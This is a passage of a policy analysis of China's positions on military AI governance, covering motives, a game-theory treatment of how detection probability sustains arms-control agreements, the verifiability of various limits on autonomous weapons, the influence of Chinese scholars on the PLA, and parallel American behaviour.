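In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The state broadcaster CCTV described it as a response to calls from the "Global South", meaning developing countries, and a way to narrow the digital technology gap. According to a Chinese industry newsletter, the signing ceremony for its founding agreement took place in July 2026, and its headquarters will be in Shanghai.

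The organization's stated purpose is to share the benefits of AI, not to limit weapons. But Jiang Bin used similar language about military AI in March, when he promised that China would work with other nations on UN-centred rules. Huang Zhong argued in 2020 that intelligent weapons would widen the gap in power between rich and poor countries. Governments that can't afford such weapons have a reason to welcome a great power that criticizes the weapons.

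Dodge and Hochberg are also suspicious of this project. They think China wants to pose as the architect of AI governance, spread technology to itself and its allies, and write the rules to its own advantage. China could be seeking both good public relations and real influence over the rules.

Reputation seems to influence where China speaks and what words it uses more than how it votes. A government that cared mainly about its reputation would vote with developing countries whenever it had little to lose, and China often hasn't. For example, it abstained in votes on autonomous weapons and on AI in nuclear command. Some developing countries are also customers, as Dong's offer of equipment at the Xiangshan Forum illustrates.

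### How to tell the explanations apart

A Chinese diplomat may at the same time fear an accidental war, want to restrain the Pentagon and enjoy praise at the UN. These motives would lead to different behaviour only if Beijing received an offer that forced it to choose between them.

If Washington offered to limit the number of attack drones on both sides and accept inspections, Beijing's response could help show its motives. A government that mostly feared an arms race would be interested. One that mostly wanted to slow a stronger rival would refuse, because China has the advantage in producing cheap drones. One that cared mostly about its reputation would praise the idea in public and delay over the details. The Party's dislike of foreign inspectors might lead it to reject the offer whatever its motive. Washington has not publicly made such an offer, so outsiders have to judge Beijing's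 motives from statements and votes that require little of it.

### When does restraint pay?

Even two governments that sincerely wanted limits would each have to ask whether the other would keep them. A simple game shows how the answer depends on detection. The numbers are invented and measure how good each result is for the country choosing:

| | The other country restrains itself | The other country builds |
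|---|---|---|
| **We restrain ourselves** | 3 | 0 |
| **We build** | 4 | 1 |

Without inspections, each country does better by building, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other builds. Both countries therefore build and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma that PLA Daily's contributor described.

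Now suppose that the two countries agree to restrain themselves and that each has a probability *q* of detecting cheating by the other. If one detects cheating, both go back to building. A cheat gets 4 if undetected and 1 if caught, so on average cheating pays:

4(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 4 − 3*q*

Keeping the agreement is worth 3 to a country, and cheating is worth 4 − 3*q* on average, where *q* is the chance of detection. The country therefore has no reason to cheat if *q* is at least one third. With a 10% chance of detection, cheating is worth 3.7 and the agreement fails, while with a 50% chance it is worth 2.5 and the agreement holds.

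So inspectors don't need to catch every violation, but the one-third threshold depends on the stakes. If secret autonomous weapons could decide a war over Taiwan, undetected cheating might be worth 7. Cheating would then be worth 7 − 6*q* on average, and inspectors would need a two-thirds chance of catching it to deter it.

Inspection can also be unnecessary when the stakes are high enough. Letting a machine launch nuclear weapons would frighten the government that owned it, so doing this secretly might have a payoff of only 2, compared with 3 for restraint. Restraint is then better even if *q* is zero. This is why Biden and Xi's 2024 promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons is believable, although neither side can check it.

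False alarms make agreements harder to keep. Suppose a country that obeys the rules still has a one-in-four chance of being wrongly accused, and that a false accusation, like a correct one, sends both sides back to building. Obeying is then worth an average of 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5 instead of 3, so the chance of detecting real cheating has to rise from a third to a half to deter it. AI agreements would be prone to this problem because evidence about software is often ambiguous.

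The longer a secret programme has to stay hidden, the more likely inspectors are to discover it. If they have a 10% chance each year, independent of other years, and the programme has to stay hidden for four years to be useful, the total chance of discovery is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. That is just enough in the original game.

Detecting violations helps only if governments respond to them. Dodge and Hochberg point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to enforce it. In the game, a violation that nobody punishes has the same effect as one that nobody detects. If governments responded to only half of the violations they found, they would have to find two thirds of all violations to keep the chance of punishment at one third.

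### What inspectors could see

Inspectors would be unlikely to detect a violation of a ban on autonomous weapons, because a country could comply for years and then add autonomy with a software update just before a war. Inspections before the update would find no violation.

Dodge and Hochberg make a similar point about large AI models. The same model can draft a legal document or a fraudulent email without any change in a country's stock of equipment. They conclude that nobody can inspect or cap the things that matter in AI, such as computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity. By their account, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument, and they edited it.

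The argument is strong for trained models, which fit on a few disks, but weaker for computing power. Large data centres need a lot of electricity and many thousands of chips from a few manufacturers. Dodge and Hochberg want strict export controls on those chips, which also depend on knowing where the chips go. They prefer export controls because these don't need China's cooperation and can help even if some chips get past them.

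Technical tools could make violations slightly easier to detect. Inspectors could calculate a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. They could later check that a drone's software still had the same fingerprint without reading the program, which would protect military secrets. But they would need access to the drone's computer, and its owner could install another version as soon as they left.

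Some limits are much easier to check than others:

| Limit | What the other country could observe | Chance of detecting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every drone strike | Almost nothing before the drones attack | Very low |
| People keep control of nuclear launch decisions | Almost nothing | Very low, but there is little reason to cheat |
| No nuclear warheads on uncrewed vehicles | The larger vehicles, and radiation at close range | Moderate with inspections |
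| No uncrewed warships in an agreed area | Ships on the surface, but not always submarines | Fairly high on the surface |
| A maximum number of large uncrewed submarines | Shipyards, ports and sea trials | Fairly high |
| Advance notice of large drone exercises | The exercises themselves | High |

Checking for nuclear warheads would be difficult, but there is a precedent. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors used radiation detectors to confirm that canisters at Soviet bases held a permitted type of missile. A similar inspection might work for Tianjiao Jiang's proposed ban on nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicles, if both navies let inspectors get close enough.

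The easier limits in the table concern objects and places, while most of the Chinese warnings are about what machines decide. A cap on large uncrewed submarines would not stop the permitted ones from choosing their own targets. The cap could still be worthwhile, because fewer submarines would mean fewer chances of an accident, and governments that had practised inspecting them might trust each other more when they discussed software.

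If a drone crashes, investigators may also be able to detect banned software by recovering the drone's computer and finding out whether it was waiting for permission to fire. The risk of being caught this way could discourage a country from using such software on peacetime patrols, but it would be a much weaker deterrent in a war that the country expected the software to help it win.

### Have the advocates changed the PLA?

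The scholars who argue for limits on military AI can reach the armed forces. On 14 January 2026, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy held a forum whose subjects included the militarization of AI. The nearly 30 participants included people from Fudan University and the PLA's National Defense University, according to CGAIG (2026), Fudan's centre for AI governance. If a teacher at the National Defense University were convinced by an argument for limits, they could pass it on to officers who later command large forces.

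However, the advocates' access does not mean that they have influenced the PLA. If they had, there should be signs that the PLA cancelled or redesigned a weapon, cut a budget, rewrote a doctrine or tightened a rule of engagement as a result. There is no public evidence that it did any of these.

The budget has moved the other way, since AI became a priority for new defence spending only in 2026. Doctrine is harder to judge. PLA Daily now prints many more articles that leave the final decision to a human commander, but these aren't orders, and they may reflect the Party's insistence on commanding the army, which long predates any Chinese dialogue about AI. "Military Rules Before Algorithms", which PLA Daily published on 1 October 2026, opens with how armies fight better, though its title might suggest restraint. It argues that superior technology doesn't automatically make an army better at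 fighting, and that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war through technology alone.

Foreigners might miss a small change in doctrine, because China has never published an official definition of intelligentized warfare in a law or white paper, as Toyo Keizai points out. Its rules of engagement are secret, so outsiders wouldn't know if the PLA already required an officer to approve every drone strike, perhaps because a scholar recommended it. Procurement notices could provide a clue if units started to require every armed drone to have a recall command or keep a record of human approvals.

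The best case for the advocates' influence comes from diplomacy. Fu Ying and other participants in the Tsinghua dialogue were calling for human control years before Xi and Biden affirmed it for nuclear weapons in 2024. In September 2026, Jiang published his proposal for a hotline on military AI incidents, and later that month the two governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Tsinghua centre says it had held 14 rounds of talks with Brookings by June 2026, so officials had plenty of opportunities to hear these ideas.

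Both agreements also have other plausible causes. In May 2024, six months before the nuclear statement, an American official publicly asked China and Russia to promise that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. Beijing may have been responding to that request, and it gave up nothing it was known to want. The incident channel may have come from American officials, who proposed notifications of AI incidents at the New York talks on 20 September. Jiang's paper was too recent to be a likely cause, although he or his colleagues may have discussed the idea privately before then. Jiang also wanted a military hotline, but the new channel grew out of talks led by trade officials.

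The Straits Times reported in September that neither government had publicly endorsed the dialogue's proposals. Governments can also influence scholars. In June, the Tsinghua centre published a collection of essays, which it presented as a contribution to the official dialogue that Xi and Trump had agreed to in May. Scholars who want officials to listen have good reason to write about subjects their leaders have already approved.

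Stronger evidence of the advocates' influence would be an official's account of where an idea came from, a PLA document that cited the dialogue, or a uniformed officer in the government talks on AI. Without any of these, the advocates may have only helped word agreements that both governments wanted anyway, which is useful but doesn't change what the PLA builds.

### America does this too

Great powers often ask for limits on weapons while building them. In 1898 Tsar Nicholas II invited other governments to a conference on limiting arms, partly because Russia could not easily afford to match Austria's new artillery. On 14 June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control atomic energy and that countries eventually give up atomic bombs. Less than three weeks later it tested one at Bikini Atoll.

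In 2023 the United States issued its declaration on responsible military AI and, a few months later, announced the Replicator programme. A Chinese analyst could have cited both to accuse Washington of the same inconsistency that Americans see in Beijing. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has observed that China and the United States agree on human control of nuclear weapons but show signs of using more AI in systems connected with them.

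Many American strategists use the same reasoning as their Chinese counterparts. Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, calls China a "peer competitor" in AI and argues that the United States must "run faster" and welcome AI without regulation based on exaggerated risks. An article in War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, warns that the more the army invests in old systems, the more its challengers will counter it with new, asymmetric ones. It recommends "leap-ahead" technologies, much as Chinese planners speak of leapfrogging.

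Washington's two messages became less balanced under Trump, who has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to move "as quickly as possible" and to deny China the technology. Chinese planners can cite such advice as a reason to hurry, just as PLA scholars once cited the Third Offset.

The two countries differ more in how much criticism they allow. In 2012 the Pentagon published a directive that required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Americans can read such rules, argue that they are too weak and ask Congress to change them. China has published no comparable rules for its own weapons, and Chinese advocates of arms control seldom criticize a PLA programme in public. Beijing can therefore call for restraint abroad without having to justify the PLA's programmes to the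 Chinese public.
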